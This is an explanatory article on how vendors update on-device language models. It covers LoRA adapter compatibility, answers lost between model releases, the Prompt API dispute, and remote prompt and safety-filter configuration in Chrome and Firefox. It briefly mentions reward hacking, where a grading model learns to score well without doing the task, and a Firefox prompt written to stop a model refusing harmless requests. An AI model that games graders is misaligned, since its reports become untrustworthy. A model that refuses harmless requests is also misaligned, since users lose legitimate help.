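| Android AICore | A background update by the system service | No published schedule | Gigabytes | Old model stays for up to three days | Temporary rise in storage use |
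| Windows (Phi Silica) | Windows Update, automatically | About monthly for each chip maker | No published figure | None in the update notices | Numbered entry in Update history |
| Firefox | Use of a feature after Mozilla changes the revision | Whenever Mozilla edits the record | Depends on the model | Mozilla can presumably restore the old revision | Public page of current revisions |
| Apple | Installation of a new system version | At least three times in about a year | Part of the system update | Only with an older system that Apple still signs | The system update itself |

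### The mathematics of adapters

LoRA usually multiplies the correction BA by a scaling factor before adding it to the base weights W. The full formula for one weight matrix is

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Here W′ is the matrix that the model uses in place of W, and r is the rank. The developer chooses α to set the strength of the correction. The product BA is a sum of r terms, so dividing by r helps keep the strength similar when the developer tries a different rank. The experiments in *MUSCLE* (2024) used r = 128 and α = 256, so the correction added to W was 2BA.

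Suppose W is 3,072 by 3,072. It contains

3,072 × 3,072 = 9,437,184 numbers.

A rank-16 adapter for this matrix contains

(3,072 × 16) + (16 × 3,072) = 98,304 numbers,

or about 1% as many. At 16 bits per number, the original matrix takes up about 19 MB and the adapter about 0.2 MB. For any d by d matrix the ratio is 2r/d, so doubling the rank doubles the size of the adapter.

The ratio is similar for a whole model. Chen and colleagues put rank-16 adapters on all the main matrices in each layer of Qwen3-1.7B, an open-weight model with 1.7 billion parameters. The adapters totaled 17.4 million parameters and took up 35 MB.

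The small rank also limits what the adapter can do. If x is the list of numbers entering the layer, the model can calculate the layer's output as

Wx + (α/r)B(Ax).

With a rank of 16, Ax contains only 16 numbers, so the adapter adjusts the output based on 16 features of the input. During training, the adapter learns features that are useful for the task.

Calculating the two parts separately also lets many features share one base model. Ten adapters of 35 MB need 350 MB, while ten full copies of Qwen3-1.7B at 16 bits per number would need about 34 GB. But if the vendor replaces the shared base model, the change affects all ten features at once.

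### Why an old adapter may not fit a new model

A new base model may need a different correction from the one the old adapter supplies, and sometimes the old adapter won't load. Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers, all with ordinary attention, the mechanism by which a model relates the words in a text to one another. Its successor, Qwen3.5-2B, has 24 layers, and only six of them use ordinary attention, so an adapter for the old model contains corrections for matrices that no longer exist. The vocabulary also grew from about 152,000 tokens to 248,000, and the tokens are numbered differently.

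If the vendor keeps the architecture and only trains the model further, the old adapter will load but may not work well. For example, if a weight is 1.0 and a task needs it to be 1.5, training produces an adapter that adds 0.5. If the vendor then releases a new base model in which the weight is 1.4, the adapter raises it to 1.9, which is 0.4 too high. Without the adapter, it would be only 0.1 too low. If the new weight were 0.9, the old adapter would raise it to 1.4 and would still be useful.

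A real model has billions of weights, and when the vendor retrains earlier layers, the inputs to later layers also change. The 16 features that A measures may then no longer mean what they did. Nobody can tell from the adapter file alone whether the adapter will still work.

Chen and colleagues measured how replacing the base model affects personal adapters, which learn one user's habits. They used film-tagging records from 19 people, who had each tagged between 92 and 251 films. The model had to predict which of 15 tags a person would give a film. They trained an adapter for each person on Qwen3-4B, then copied it to a later release with the same architecture. Accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points on average, and it fell for 18 of the 19 people. With the copied adapters, the later release also got 23% of the previously correct answers wrong.

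Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *ReLoRA* that an old adapter can still be better than none after the base model is updated. They trained an adapter for Llama 3.1 8B, then updated the base model in four stages by training it on biomedical papers, Amazon reviews, computer science papers and finally news articles. After each stage, they tested the old adapter on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The updated model with the adapter always scored lower than the original model had with it, but higher than the updated model without an adapter.

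The old adapter worked best after the news stage, even though the base model had received the most extra training by then. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because news articles were closer to Llama's original training text. The amount of retraining is therefore a poor guide to whether an old adapter will still work.

Neither experiment used Gemini Nano, Phi Silica or Apple's model, so the size of the loss may be different there.

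Ordinary program code is easier to carry over to a new model than an adapter is, because the code can call the same functions whichever weights are behind them, while an adapter changes the calculation inside the model. In April 2026, Google told Android developers that code they wrote for Gemma 4 would automatically work on phones with Gemini Nano 4.

### Retraining and transferring adapters

The reliable solution is to train a new adapter, which takes data, computing time and testing. Xu and colleagues give the example of a company with 2,000 adapters. If each needs four hours on an Nvidia A100, a powerful data-centre chip, retraining them all for a new base model takes 8,000 hours of chip time. Their method starts training from a mixture of the old adapter and the change in the base model. It prepared adapters up to 8.9 times as fast as the methods they compared it with.

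The mixture greatly affects accuracy. On a test that involved sorting newsgroup posts by topic, accuracy was 35.6% when the base model's change and the adapter both had a mixing weight of 1, and 77.2% when their mixing weights were 0.6 and 1.9. To do the same, a developer needs the model weights of both base models and enough test data to find the right mixture.

Other researchers have tried to convert adapters without any training. *LoRA-X* (2025) uses similarities between the layers of different versions of a model, with examples from image generators. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) uses linear algebra to map an adapter from one language model onto another, even if their matrices have different sizes. These methods would suit vendors that update often, but they depend on finding corresponding parts in the two models. When Chen and colleagues tried one published mapping on an upgrade between two of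 Microsoft's Phi models, it performed poorly.

The vendor can't retrain personal adapters on its servers because it doesn't have the user's private data, and the phone may have deleted that data too. In the film-tagging experiment, replacing the personal adapter with the vendor's general one lowered accuracy by 15.4 percentage points in the upgrade to Qwen3.5-2B and by 12.1 points in the upgrade to Qwen3.5-4B. Retraining on the saved tags more than made up the loss.

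Chen and colleagues built a system called Heirloom that does not need the saved tags. The phone first runs the old model, with its personal adapter, on film descriptions it has kept, and records the probability the model assigns to each tag. It then unloads the old model and trains an adapter for the new model so that it produces similar probabilities. Accuracy stayed about the same as before the upgrade. On a OnePlus 15 phone, one transfer took 38 minutes and used 20% of the battery.

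Heirloom works only if the old base model is still on the phone when the new one arrives, and on a system like AICore or iOS, only the vendor can arrange this. AICore's three-day retention period would be long enough, but Google describes it only as a safeguard against errors. A vendor that deleted the old model immediately would also prevent the transfer of what that model had learned about the user.

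### How Apple withdrew support for developers' adapters

Apple let developers train adapters for the model in its version 26 operating systems. Training required a Mac with at least 32 GB of memory, or a Linux machine with graphics processors. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* recommended between 100 and 1,000 examples for a basic task and at least 5,000 for a complex one. Each adapter took up about 160 MB. Anyone could test one locally, but developers needed Apple's permission to release it in an app.

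Apple warned developers that they would have to retrain their adapters for system updates. Each version of the training toolkit contained the files for one version of the model, so developers had to train a separate adapter for each model version on their users' devices. Apple advised them to keep the adapters on a server and have each device download the one that matched its system. An app that supported three versions of the model would need three adapters, which would take up about 480 MB on the server, and three rounds of quality and safety tests.

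Some developers also trained a draft model, a small model that predicts the next few tokens so that the main model can check them all at once, which speeds up its answers. They had to train it to match the adapter, so a new adapter also meant retraining the draft model.

Adapters needed retraining as early as the toolkit's second beta version, which was for a new base model. Apple then released version 26.0.0, which it listed as compatible with iOS 26. It listed no separate toolkit for iOS 26.4, although that update brought a new on-device model. Apple may have kept the older model available for adapters, or judged the two models similar enough not to need a new toolkit, but the list includes no explanation.

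Apple then ended the programme. A developer whose apps used custom adapters asked in a forum thread called *Adapter Training Toolkit* when the version for the new systems would arrive, so they could plan the retraining. The reply was "Sorry, we're no longer supporting adapters as of OS 27." An Apple support engineer confirmed in scwl's thread, *Download link broken for Foundation Models Adaptor Training Toolkit*, that the company had deprecated the toolkit. Apple now warns on its download page that version 26.0.0 doesn't work with the version 27 systems.

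Developers could previously respond to a new model by retraining their adapters, but version 27 removed that option. An adapter could keep working for people who stayed on iOS 26, but once someone installed iOS 27, the app could no longer use it, even if nothing in the app had changed. During the transition, an app that served users on both versions needed two ways of doing the same task.

One alternative is to put the instructions and examples into the prompt. Apple had always recommended trying this first, but it offered adapters partly because sending a long prompt with every request slows the model down. In February 2026, Apple said the model's context window, which limits how much text it can handle at once, was 4,096 tokens. That leaves room for about 40 examples of 100 tokens each, far fewer than the 5,000 recommended for training a complex adapter.

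Developers can also send requests to the larger model on Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers, but those requests don't work offline. Or they can supply their own on-device model through Core AI, the framework that Apple's engineer suggested, or through Apple's MLX software. With their own model, they choose the weights and decide when to change them. But a model with 3 billion parameters at 4 bits each is a 1.5 GB download, more than nine times the size of one of the old adapters, and every app that supplies its own model may need a separate copy.

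Even then, the app depends on Apple's system updates. Core AI can prepare a model for a particular device, and the app can then delete the original file to save space. *Specialized models across OS updates*, a developer's question to Apple, points out that a system update invalidates the prepared copy. An app that had deleted the original would apparently have to download the whole model again after every update. The developer asked whether this was intentional and whether minor updates had the same effect.

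Microsoft still offers adapters for Phi Silica through an experimental programming interface. Microsoft's *LoRA Fine-Tuning for Phi Silica* recommends at least a few thousand training examples and says a training job on the company's cloud service usually takes 45 to 60 minutes. It tells developers to train on the latest version of the model but doesn't say what to do with the adapter when Windows Update installs the next one. At the recent pace of about one release a month, a developer who wanted an adapter for every version would need to train and test about 12 a year.

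## How behaviour shifts when a model is replaced

A new model can score higher than the old one and still break an application, because the score is an average over many prompts and the application depends on particular ones. Suppose a developer has 1,000 test prompts and the old model passes 900 of them. The new model passes 70 that the old one failed, but fails 50 that the old one passed. Its score is

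900 − 50 + 70 = 920,

yet 50 tasks that used to work have stopped working. If one of them is extracting the date from a booking email, a calendar app may start missing appointments.

A negative flip is an input that the old model handled correctly and the new one does not. A positive flip is the reverse. An update that fixes 70 prompts and breaks 50 raises the number of correct answers by 20, as does an update that fixes 20 and breaks none, so the score alone doesn't show how many prompts an update broke.

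A negative flip is an input that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong. Suppose the old model answers 900 of 1,000 prompts correctly, and the new model fails 80, including 50 that the old model got right. Researchers calculate the negative flip rate in two ways. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on image classifiers, divides the negative flips by all inputs, which gives 50/1,000, or 5%. Others divide by the inputs that the old model got right, which gives 50/900, or 5.6%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) also measures the share of the new model's errors that are negative flips, which is 50/80, or 62.5%.

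### How often language models flip

*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) reported negative flips across text classification tasks, even after very slight changes in training. A model may give two answers almost equal scores, so a small change in its weights can reverse their order.

In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) measured flips between real releases of open-weight models. They gave the old and new versions the same multiple-choice, mathematics and programming questions, with the temperature set to 0 so that random sampling didn't affect the answers. The table shows their results for five updates on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, and MATH, a set of competition problems.

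| Update | MMLU-Pro: change in score (points) | MMLU-Pro: correct answers lost | MATH: change in score (points) | MATH: correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | +2.1 | 365 of 1,245 (29.3%) | +7.5 | 180 of 3,437 (5.2%) |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6 | 277 of 951 (29.1%) | +23.6 | 228 of 1,139 (20.0%) |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | +1.8 | 234 of 826 (28.3%) | +1.8 | 248 of 449 (55.2%) |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | +8.2 | 274 of 999 (27.4%) | +19.6 | 152 of 2,510 (6.1%) |
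| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +14.2 | 217 of 880 (24.7%) | +32.0 | 115 of 650 (17.7%) |

Even Gemma, which gained 14.2 points on MMLU-Pro, failed about a quarter of the benchmark questions that its earlier version had answered correctly. In one case, Qwen 2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but Qwen 3 chose the howler monkey.

Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses, because the models had to answer MMLU-Pro without working through the problem first, and the old versions got only 28% to 42% of the questions right. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems that the models solved step by step, the two Qwen updates lost only 2.6% and 4.2% of the previously correct answers. An app that gives its model easy tasks may therefore have far fewer flips than these models had on MMLU-Pro. All these models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, at least about twice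 as many as the larger version of Gemini Nano, so the rates for on-device models may differ.

Sheng and Lu also tried to predict which answers had flipped. On the MMLU-Pro questions that the old model had answered correctly, the new model's confidence ranked a flipped answer as riskier than an unflipped one 82% to 85% of the time. An app in use can't identify those questions. On all the questions, the figure fell to between 59% and 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

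They then tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. In the best case, an update to Gemma tested on programming problems, this repaired 5 of 17 negative flips and raised the overall score by 1.8 points. With similar warning signals, it left the score unchanged in a second case and lowered it by 0.3 points in a third, because the old model got some questions wrong that the new one could answer. The method also requires keeping both models on the device.

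### Training a model to flip less

A vendor can try to prevent flips during training. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* treats this as an optimisation problem with a limit: make the new model as accurate as possible while keeping the negative flip rate at or near zero. Training can't easily enforce a count of flips, so the method replaces the limit with a penalty:

total loss = task loss + λ × (difference from the old model's predictions).

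Training then minimises the total loss. This is a form of distillation, in which one model is trained to imitate another. A larger λ preserves more of the old model's behaviour, including some of its mistakes. The same researchers also reduced flips by combining the predictions of several models, but that would multiply the computation on a phone.

Apple's 2024 paper *MUSCLE* applied the idea to language models by training an adapter that keeps the new model compatible with the old one. Moving from Llama 1 to Llama 2 barely changed accuracy on one multiple-choice task, from 72.7% to 72.9%, but 10.3% of the answers were negative flips. The adapter cut that rate by about two-fifths and raised accuracy to 79.5%. On another task, moving from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 raised accuracy by eight points with a flip rate of only 3.1%, and the adapter increased that rate slightly.

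In one study, negative flips, where the new model gets something wrong that the old one got right, were more common when the new model was only slightly better. A vendor that updates its model every month may make only a small improvement with each release and still break some tasks.

Later work extended the approach to other kinds of training. *FlipGuard* (2024) tries to limit flips when developers train a model on people's preferences between answers. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) limits the flip rate when teaching a model to decline questions it can't answer. The method doesn't change the answering model. It only adds the option to abstain, with a threshold chosen to limit the loss of correct answers. A vendor could apply a similar limit to a safety update by checking how many harmless requests the new version would start refusing.

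### What developers can do

App developers can't retrain the vendor's model, but they can test their prompts on it. Apple's *Updating prompts for new model versions* advises them to record the old model's outputs, compare them with the new model's, and write a separate prompt for each version where necessary. Apple includes the older model only in its beta programme, so developers need to record its outputs while they still have access to it.

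An app can choose its prompt based on the operating system version. Apple's example uses one prompt for versions 26.0 to 26.3 and another for 26.4 and later. Unless the developer revises the app, it will also send the second prompt to the new model in iOS 27, although that prompt was written for the previous model. Developers who keep their prompts on their own server can correct this without releasing a new version of the app. They can also try the new prompt on a few users first and restore the old one if it works badly. Apple suggests saving a copy of the prompt on the device so that the feature still works offline.

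A test set needs to be fairly large to catch rare failures. If an update breaks 1% of inputs, the chance that a random sample of n inputs includes at least one failure is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

This is about 39% for 50 inputs and 95% for 300. At temperatures above 0, the developer should also run each prompt several times on both models, because the same model's answers can vary by chance.

Websites have fewer options. They can't choose a prompt to match the model's version, because Chrome hides it from them, and they can't keep using an older model. Ellis (2025), in *Chrome Built-in-AI version control*, contrasted this with teaching pages that still run on a version of a JavaScript library from about five years earlier. Developers can rerun their tests when the model on their own computers changes, but their visitors may have a different version or the smaller variant of Gemini Nano.

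Structured output helps prevent answers in a format the site's code can't handle. The site supplies a pattern or a JSON schema, a formal description of the data it expects, and the browser forces the model's answer to fit. A site that sorts reviews could allow only "positive", "negative" and "neutral". After an update, the model couldn't break the site's code by returning "mostly positive", but it could still label a negative review as neutral.

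### Fixed versions, advance notice and automatic updates

Vendors could let applications stay on a fixed version, a practice often called version pinning. They could also announce each change in advance and offer both the old and new models for a while, or update everyone automatically, as Chrome does.

| Policy | Security | Storage | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed versions | Known flaws remain until the application moves to a newer model | One copy of every version in use; three versions of a 4 GB model need 12 GB | Best, as long as the old file remains available |
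| Advance notice | Applications that wait also wait for the fixes | Two copies during the notice period | Developers can compare the models before the switch, but lose the old one afterwards |
| Automatic updates | Fixes reach devices soonest | One copy, plus a second during the download | Worst; the same prompt may give a different answer the next day |

Advance notice takes extra storage when devices keep the old model alongside the new one. If a vendor released a model every month and kept the old one available for 30 days, devices would nearly always hold both. Even a fixed version can give different answers on different machines, because differences between chips can affect the arithmetic.

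For most consumer features, automatic updates with a preview for developers seem the best compromise, because a shared model gets fixes quickly and takes up the least space. A clinic that may have to reproduce last year's summaries would do better to supply its own model and keep the file. The vendor may be able to make some urgent fixes without new weights, by correcting the output filter or the inference runtime.

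### The dispute over the Prompt API

The Prompt API is a set of browser functions that let a website send its own instructions to the browser's model. The website's developer writes the prompt, and the browser's vendor can replace the model without knowing how well that prompt will work on the new one. By contrast, the vendor can adjust the prompt behind a function such as Summarizer.create() to suit each new model. Denicola, who worked on both kinds of function at Google, asked reviewers to treat them separately for reasons like this.

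Bogadi (2026), in *Intent to Ship*, announced on 1 April that Google planned to release the Prompt API to websites in Chrome 148. Google mainly argues that one shared model saves users from downloading a separate model for every site. It also argues that developers already expect answers to vary between models, and that the same code works with both Google's and Microsoft's models.

Mozilla expects developers to fit their prompts to one model's habits, and opposes the API for that reason. In Mozilla's objection, which heresie-dabord quotes, a developer describes writing announcements for a home speaker with a British voice. Gemini first wrote in an American style, then in an exaggerated imitation of British speech, so the developer had to keep refining the prompt. Another model might not exaggerate, and could sound flat if the prompt told it to tone things down.

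According to daily.dev's summary, Mozilla compares this to the early 2000s, when many websites checked which browser a visitor had and worked properly only in some. If sites depended on the particular way Gemini Nano responds, other browsers would have to imitate it or give their users worse results. Google would also find it harder to improve the model, because any update could break sites that relied on the old version. People in the debate call this calcification.

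Mozilla also objects that Chrome's version comes with Google's Generative AI Prohibited Uses Policy, so one company's terms would govern a function meant for the whole web. Mozilla wants developers to experiment with browser extensions first, including one that lets them specify the model.

Denicola, of Google, raised the compatibility problem on domenic.me in 2025, asking whether a site built for Gemini Nano 2 would break in Edge or when Chrome moved to Nano 3. He recommended using structured output or choosing tasks where varied answers are acceptable, such as describing images.

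#### Microsoft's objection

On 30 April 2026, in the discussion of Bogadi's announcement, Alex Russell of Microsoft's Edge team wrote that a model without version numbers would cause "serious application breakage" if sites used it for their core functions. Russell wanted websites to be able to request a version or particular capabilities, and suggested first testing the move to Google's next model in a limited trial.

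Reilly Grant of Google replied that sites could already check for capabilities such as image input, but insisted on the question of versions that "the browser picks the model." Grant was willing to consider showing the version number, but worried that sites would use it to turn away browsers with other models. Google had already moved from Nano 2 to Nano 3 during a trial, but Grant acknowledged that the trial had few users and expected to learn more from an update after the release.

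Russell argued that this was the wrong order, because a public release makes an interface much harder to change. On 4 May, Russell said Edge would switch the API off for the time being. Ten days later, however, Chrome's *An experimental polyfill for the Prompt API* (2026) listed Edge as a supported browser.

Sheng and Lu's results support Russell's concern, because models lost correct answers even when the old and new versions came from the same developer. Switching between Google's and Microsoft's models could easily cause as many losses. There is also some evidence for Google's view, since the Chromium engineers who approve new web features were pleased with how closely the two browsers' results matched in a recent manual comparison.

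#### Attempts at a compromise

Those engineers had approved the release in early April, but returned to the matter after Russell's objection. On 22 May they asked Google's team what it could deliver within three to six months in four areas:

- a public set of tests, based on real uses, for comparing the quality of different browsers' models
- willingness to make changes that break existing sites if this helps browsers work alike
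- an open-source version in Chromium that performs about as well as Chrome's
- reports on the problems developers encounter when Google changes the model

Testing may be the hardest part. In April, Chrome's experimental edition passed 90 of 95 tests of the parts Google planned to release, but these tests mostly check whether the functions work, not whether the model's answers are good. The Technical Architecture Group (TAG) reviews designs for the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). When it discussed the API in 2025, one member asked how anyone would write a test case for it. W3C TAG's *Prompt API* (2025) records another member's suggestion that a second model grade the answers, and the objection that this invites reward hacking, where a model learns to get high grades without doing the task well.

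The TAG published a critical assessment in August 2025, then withdrew it and apologised after Denicola pointed out errors, including quotations that didn't appear in Google's documents. In November, Cáceres (2025) reported for the TAG that its members couldn't agree on a resolution. They worried about prompts that suit only one model, repeated downloads of several gigabytes, and pages that get different results after an update. But they opposed showing websites the model's name, because sites might then exclude some users. They acknowledged that a site might be able to identify the version anyway by sending the model test questions.

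At a meeting on 28 May 2026, Mozilla's Benjamin VanderSloot proposed that the browser download one of several different models, without letting the website choose which (W3C, *WebML CG Teleconference*, 2026). If three models were equally common, a prompt that worked on only one would fail for about two-thirds of visitors, so the developer would have a strong reason to fix it. The vendor would have to maintain and test all three models.

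Grant liked the idea but wasn't sure how fully random models would work. Grant rejected letting websites choose a model because a site could learn which models a visitor had installed and use that to help track the person across the web, and because several large models would fill up the disk.

According to W3C's minutes, the group decided on 11 June that the specification should require a permissively licensed model, supplied by the browser or the operating system. This was a response to Mozilla's objection about one company's terms, but the group still had to decide which licences would qualify. The requirement doesn't prevent sites from depending on a particular model, because permissively licensed models can still behave differently from one another.

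Chrome went ahead with the release on desktop computers in May. MDN's *Prompt API*, a reference page for web developers, calls the technology experimental and says two browser vendors oppose it. One is Mozilla, and the other is probably Apple, since Google's list of supported browsers also shows a decided position for Safari. In August 2026 the API was still a proposal in a W3C community group, which had scheduled its next in-person meeting for 27 October in Dublin, according to W3C's minutes from that month.

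## Changing prompts, sampling settings and output filters remotely

A vendor can change what an on-device model writes without replacing its weights. If Chrome's summaries are too long, Google can send a lower length limit or a new prompt with an instruction to write fewer sentences. A prompt is a few kilobytes, compared with about 4 GB for the weights, so a device can download a new prompt almost instantly. The base model's version number stays the same.

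### Chrome's execution configuration

Chrome downloads its summarising prompt separately from the browser's public code. Island's engineer traced the download to the Optimization Guide, a part of the browser that fetches and manages AI models. It can handle about 70 kinds of item, with separate ones for summarising, the writing tools and the Prompt API, so Google can change the summarising prompt without changing the others.

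The prompt file is a protocol buffer, a compact binary format. Island's engineer decoded it into readable text using the public definition of its fields from Chromium (2024). The definition shows what Google can set, but only the downloaded file contains the current values.

Each feature has one entry in the file. Its prompt comes in pieces. Chrome fills them in from the request and joins them in order, leaving out any piece whose conditions don't match. Google could use this to add one sentence when a website wants a headline and another when it wants bullet points. Chrome can start feeding the pieces that make up the context to the model early, then add the rest when the feature runs.

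Both groups have a maximum number of tokens, and the context also has a minimum. Suppose an article has 3,000 tokens and the minimum is 1,000. If Chrome has processed 1,400 tokens when the user asks for a summary, it can drop the other 1,600 and start writing. A slower computer might therefore summarise less of the same article. Google can prevent this by setting the minimum equal to the maximum, but some users would then wait longer.

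Another field gives the rank of the feature's adapter, the r in the LoRA formula. This number describes the adapter file, so Google can't make an adapter more capable by editing the number alone.

The output settings include a maximum length. Google can also make Chrome wait for a complete answer before interpreting it, or force the answer to match a JSON schema or a regular expression (a text pattern). The expression "yes|no", for example, would limit the model to those two answers.

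Redaction rules also use regular expressions. In Chromium's definition, a rule can reject the whole answer, remove the matching text every time, or remove it only if it doesn't appear in the input. The last option suits details like phone numbers, since the summary of an article may need a number from the article, but the model has probably made up any number that isn't there. Google can also specify replacement text.

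The file also contains test prompts for checking the model and the device after a download. Chrome checks whether the answer to each prompt contains a specified string, ignoring capitalisation. For example, a prompt might ask for the capital of France, with "paris" as the string. This would catch a graphics chip that made the model produce gibberish, but a wrong answer that mentioned Paris would also pass. A few tests like this can't show whether a model has become worse at summarising.

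### How temperature and top-k change the odds

The configuration can set a temperature and a top-k value for each feature. Suppose a summary so far reads "The flight was", and the model gives three possible next words these scores, or logits: 2 for "delayed", 1 for "cancelled" and 0 for "moved". For a word with logit z at temperature T, the probability is exp(z/T) divided by the sum of the exponentials for all three words.

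At a temperature of 1, the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At a temperature of 0.5, the scores double to 4, 2 and 0, and the exponentials become 54.60, 7.39 and 1. The probabilities are then about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02.

| Setting | "delayed" | "cancelled" | "moved" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
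| Temperature 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Temperature 1, top-k of 2 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Top-k of 1, any temperature | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Consider a model writing about a flight described in an article, where its most likely next word is "delayed". If the flight was delayed, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of a wrong word from 33% to 13%, and a top-k of 1 removes the error because the model always picks its most likely word. If the flight was moved instead, lowering the temperature makes the right word less likely, and a top-k of 1 rules it out. Lowering these settings makes a model more consistent, which helps only when its most likely word is usually right.

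Small differences add up over a whole summary. If the same odds applied to 20 words in a row, the model would choose the most likely word every time in about 0.03% of summaries at a temperature of 1 and about 6% at 0.5. A vendor could make summaries noticeably more or less varied by changing only the temperature.

### Chrome's text-safety settings

Chrome can use a second model to score text for categories such as toxicity, sexual content and health. The settings in Chromium (2023) give each category a threshold, and Chrome filters text that scores at or above it. The thresholds can differ between features. If Google lowered a threshold from 0.8 to 0.6, Chrome would start blocking an answer that scored 0.7, although neither model had changed.

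Chrome can check the request before it reaches the model, the raw output, and the finished answer together with the request. The combined check matters because a reply like "Yes, that's safe" can be harmless or dangerous depending on the question.

For answers that appear word by word, Google can set how many tokens the model must generate before Chrome's first safety check and between later checks. Without these settings, Chrome shows nothing until the answer is complete. Google can also choose whether Chrome immediately cancels a partial answer that looks unsafe, or hides the text and lets the model continue in case the rest of the sentence makes it acceptable.

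The settings can include a list of permitted languages and how confident Chrome must be in its language detection. Google could open a feature to Portuguese speakers by adding one entry to the list, if the model already wrote good Portuguese.

The execution configuration has two more safety fields. One allows a feature to run without text-safety checks if Google hasn't configured any. The other helps build a request for a server to evaluate the text's safety, and the request can include the address of the page the user was on. A feature that used this field would depend on a server for its safety check even though its model ran locally. Chromium's definition doesn't show which features use it, if any do.

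### Firefox's model settings and block lists

Mozilla has a public page showing the live contents of the five Remote Settings collections that hold Firefox's AI settings. Mozilla uses one of them, ml-inference-options, to set each feature's default model, revision and quantisation, which is the number of bits the file uses for each weight. According to Mozilla's *Running the pipeline API*, the usual default is 8 bits. Changing a model with 360 million parameters to 4 bits would shrink its file from about 360 MB to 180 MB, but it could also change some answers. Unlike a new prompt, this change would replace the weights, because Firefox would have to download a different file.

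Another collection, ml-model-allow-deny-list, contains the beginnings of web addresses, each marked "allow" or "deny". Before fetching a model file, Firefox compares the file's address with the list. It checks the denied entries first and refuses any address that matches no entry. Mozilla can therefore allow everything from one organisation except a single faulty version. The engineer who proposed the list in a Mozilla bug report meant it to cover anything from one "rogue model" to a whole domain.

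The check happens before a download, so a new entry might not affect a copy already on the disk. People who want to experiment with other models can turn the check off with an environment variable, a setting they give Firefox when they start it.

Firefox's link previews show how the blocked words work. The feature summarises a page before the user opens it, and Mozilla's *Preview webpages in Firefox with link preview* explains that its AI runs on the user's device. Mozilla's code shows that the feature uses SmolLM2-360M, a small open-weight model. The default prompt is in Firefox's public source code, and the September 2025 version asks for "at most three very short sentences".

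The blocked words come from the ml-inference-words-block-list collection, which has separate lists for different languages. A single match can remove the whole preview, not just the blocked word. In a test written by Mozilla's developers, the feature produced three sentences with the block list off, and none with the list on and a blocked word in the first sentence.

Mozilla's code can look for a blocked term as a whole word or anywhere in the text. In an example from the code's comments, a whole-word search for "spam" misses "isspam", which the other search finds. Neither search finds "s_p_a_m". If "hell" is banned, searching anywhere in the text would also block "hello".

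### Smart Window's prompts go to hosted models

Smart Window is an assistant in Firefox that can answer questions about open tabs, summarise pages and search a person's browsing history. In Mozilla's June 2026 code, the assistant's model runs on a remote server rather than the user's computer, unless the user has set up another server. Firefox gets the prompt from Mozilla's settings server, adds the user's message and sends both to the hosted model. Mozilla's *Model choices in Smart Window* lists Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, and notes that Firefox may remove models at any time.

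The prompts are in a collection called ai-window-prompts. A copy published by Mozilla includes version 2.19 of the chat prompt for Qwen, last changed on 20 March 2026. The prompt is several pages long and sets a temperature of 1.0.

Much of the prompt works around specific faults. Smart Window can't display tables, so Mozilla tells the model not to write any, shows it a wrong example and a right one, and repeats the rule in the last line, which suggests that stating it once wasn't enough. The model's knowledge ends in July 2024, so Mozilla tells it to search the web for weather, prices and current office holders.

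Mozilla also adjusts the prompt for each model. In the Qwen version, it tells the model not to refuse harmless requests and gives questions about Harry Potter as an example. The safety rules for gpt-oss-120b don't include this instruction, probably because the two models make different mistakes.

Firefox chooses a prompt by the prompt's major version, the number before the dot. In Mozilla's April 2026 code, the chat feature needs a version 2 prompt, so it would accept 2.20 but not 3.0. This lets Mozilla write a prompt for a new version of the browser without breaking older ones. But Mozilla keeps only the latest minor version for each model, so someone who preferred 2.18 can't select it.

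Mozilla seems to change the prompts often. In its January 2026 code, the chat feature still used major version 1. If Mozilla numbers every revision, it wrote about 20 revisions of major version 2 in under three months.

Users can choose Firefox's chat model, but Firefox can store this choice as a number, and Mozilla decides which model the number refers to. Mozilla's bug report *use remotely provided model name and owners when showing model choices* was about correcting the displayed names. In it, a developer explained that Firefox should use a remotely changed model even if the settings page still showed the old name.

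The user's choice of model also applied only to the chat. In the April code, Smart Window used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite by default to generate memories, which are notes about the user drawn from past conversations, even if the user had picked Qwen for the chat. Mozilla supplied the prompts for generating memories too, including one called a sensitivity filter.

Mozilla's *Custom Models in Smart Window* explains how to connect a different hosted model or one on the user's own computer, for example through a program called Ollama. According to Mozilla's *Smart Window Privacy Notice*, the chosen service then processes the user's information. But the April code gave such models a generic chat prompt from Mozilla's settings server. Mozilla could therefore change the instructions overnight, even for an open-weight model that a person ran at home and whose weights they controlled. Users could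 avoid this by writing a replacement prompt in Firefox's advanced preferences.

### When the remote prompt doesn't load

Mozilla originally included a second set of prompts in Firefox. Mozilla's *[AI Window] Load prompt and configs from remote settings with local prompts* describes them as a fallback for when Remote Settings malfunctions. In the January code, Firefox looked for a remote prompt first and opened the matching local file if it found none.

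By April, Mozilla had replaced this arrangement with a new fallback, a copy of the whole ai-window-prompts collection packaged with the browser. Mozilla says Firefox loads this kind of copy when it has no stored records, for example in a new user profile that hasn't yet contacted the settings server. If Firefox found no suitable record, the code stopped with an error. A Mozilla file listing from December 2026 no longer shows a folder of separate local prompts.

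A packaged copy contains the same prompts Mozilla was sending to users at the time, whereas developers could forget to update a separate set of files. But the copy can still be out of date. If a company's firewall blocked the settings server but not the AI server, Smart Window would keep running with its stored or packaged prompts and wouldn't receive new safety rules from Mozilla. Firefox's source code also contains a fallback list of blocked words.

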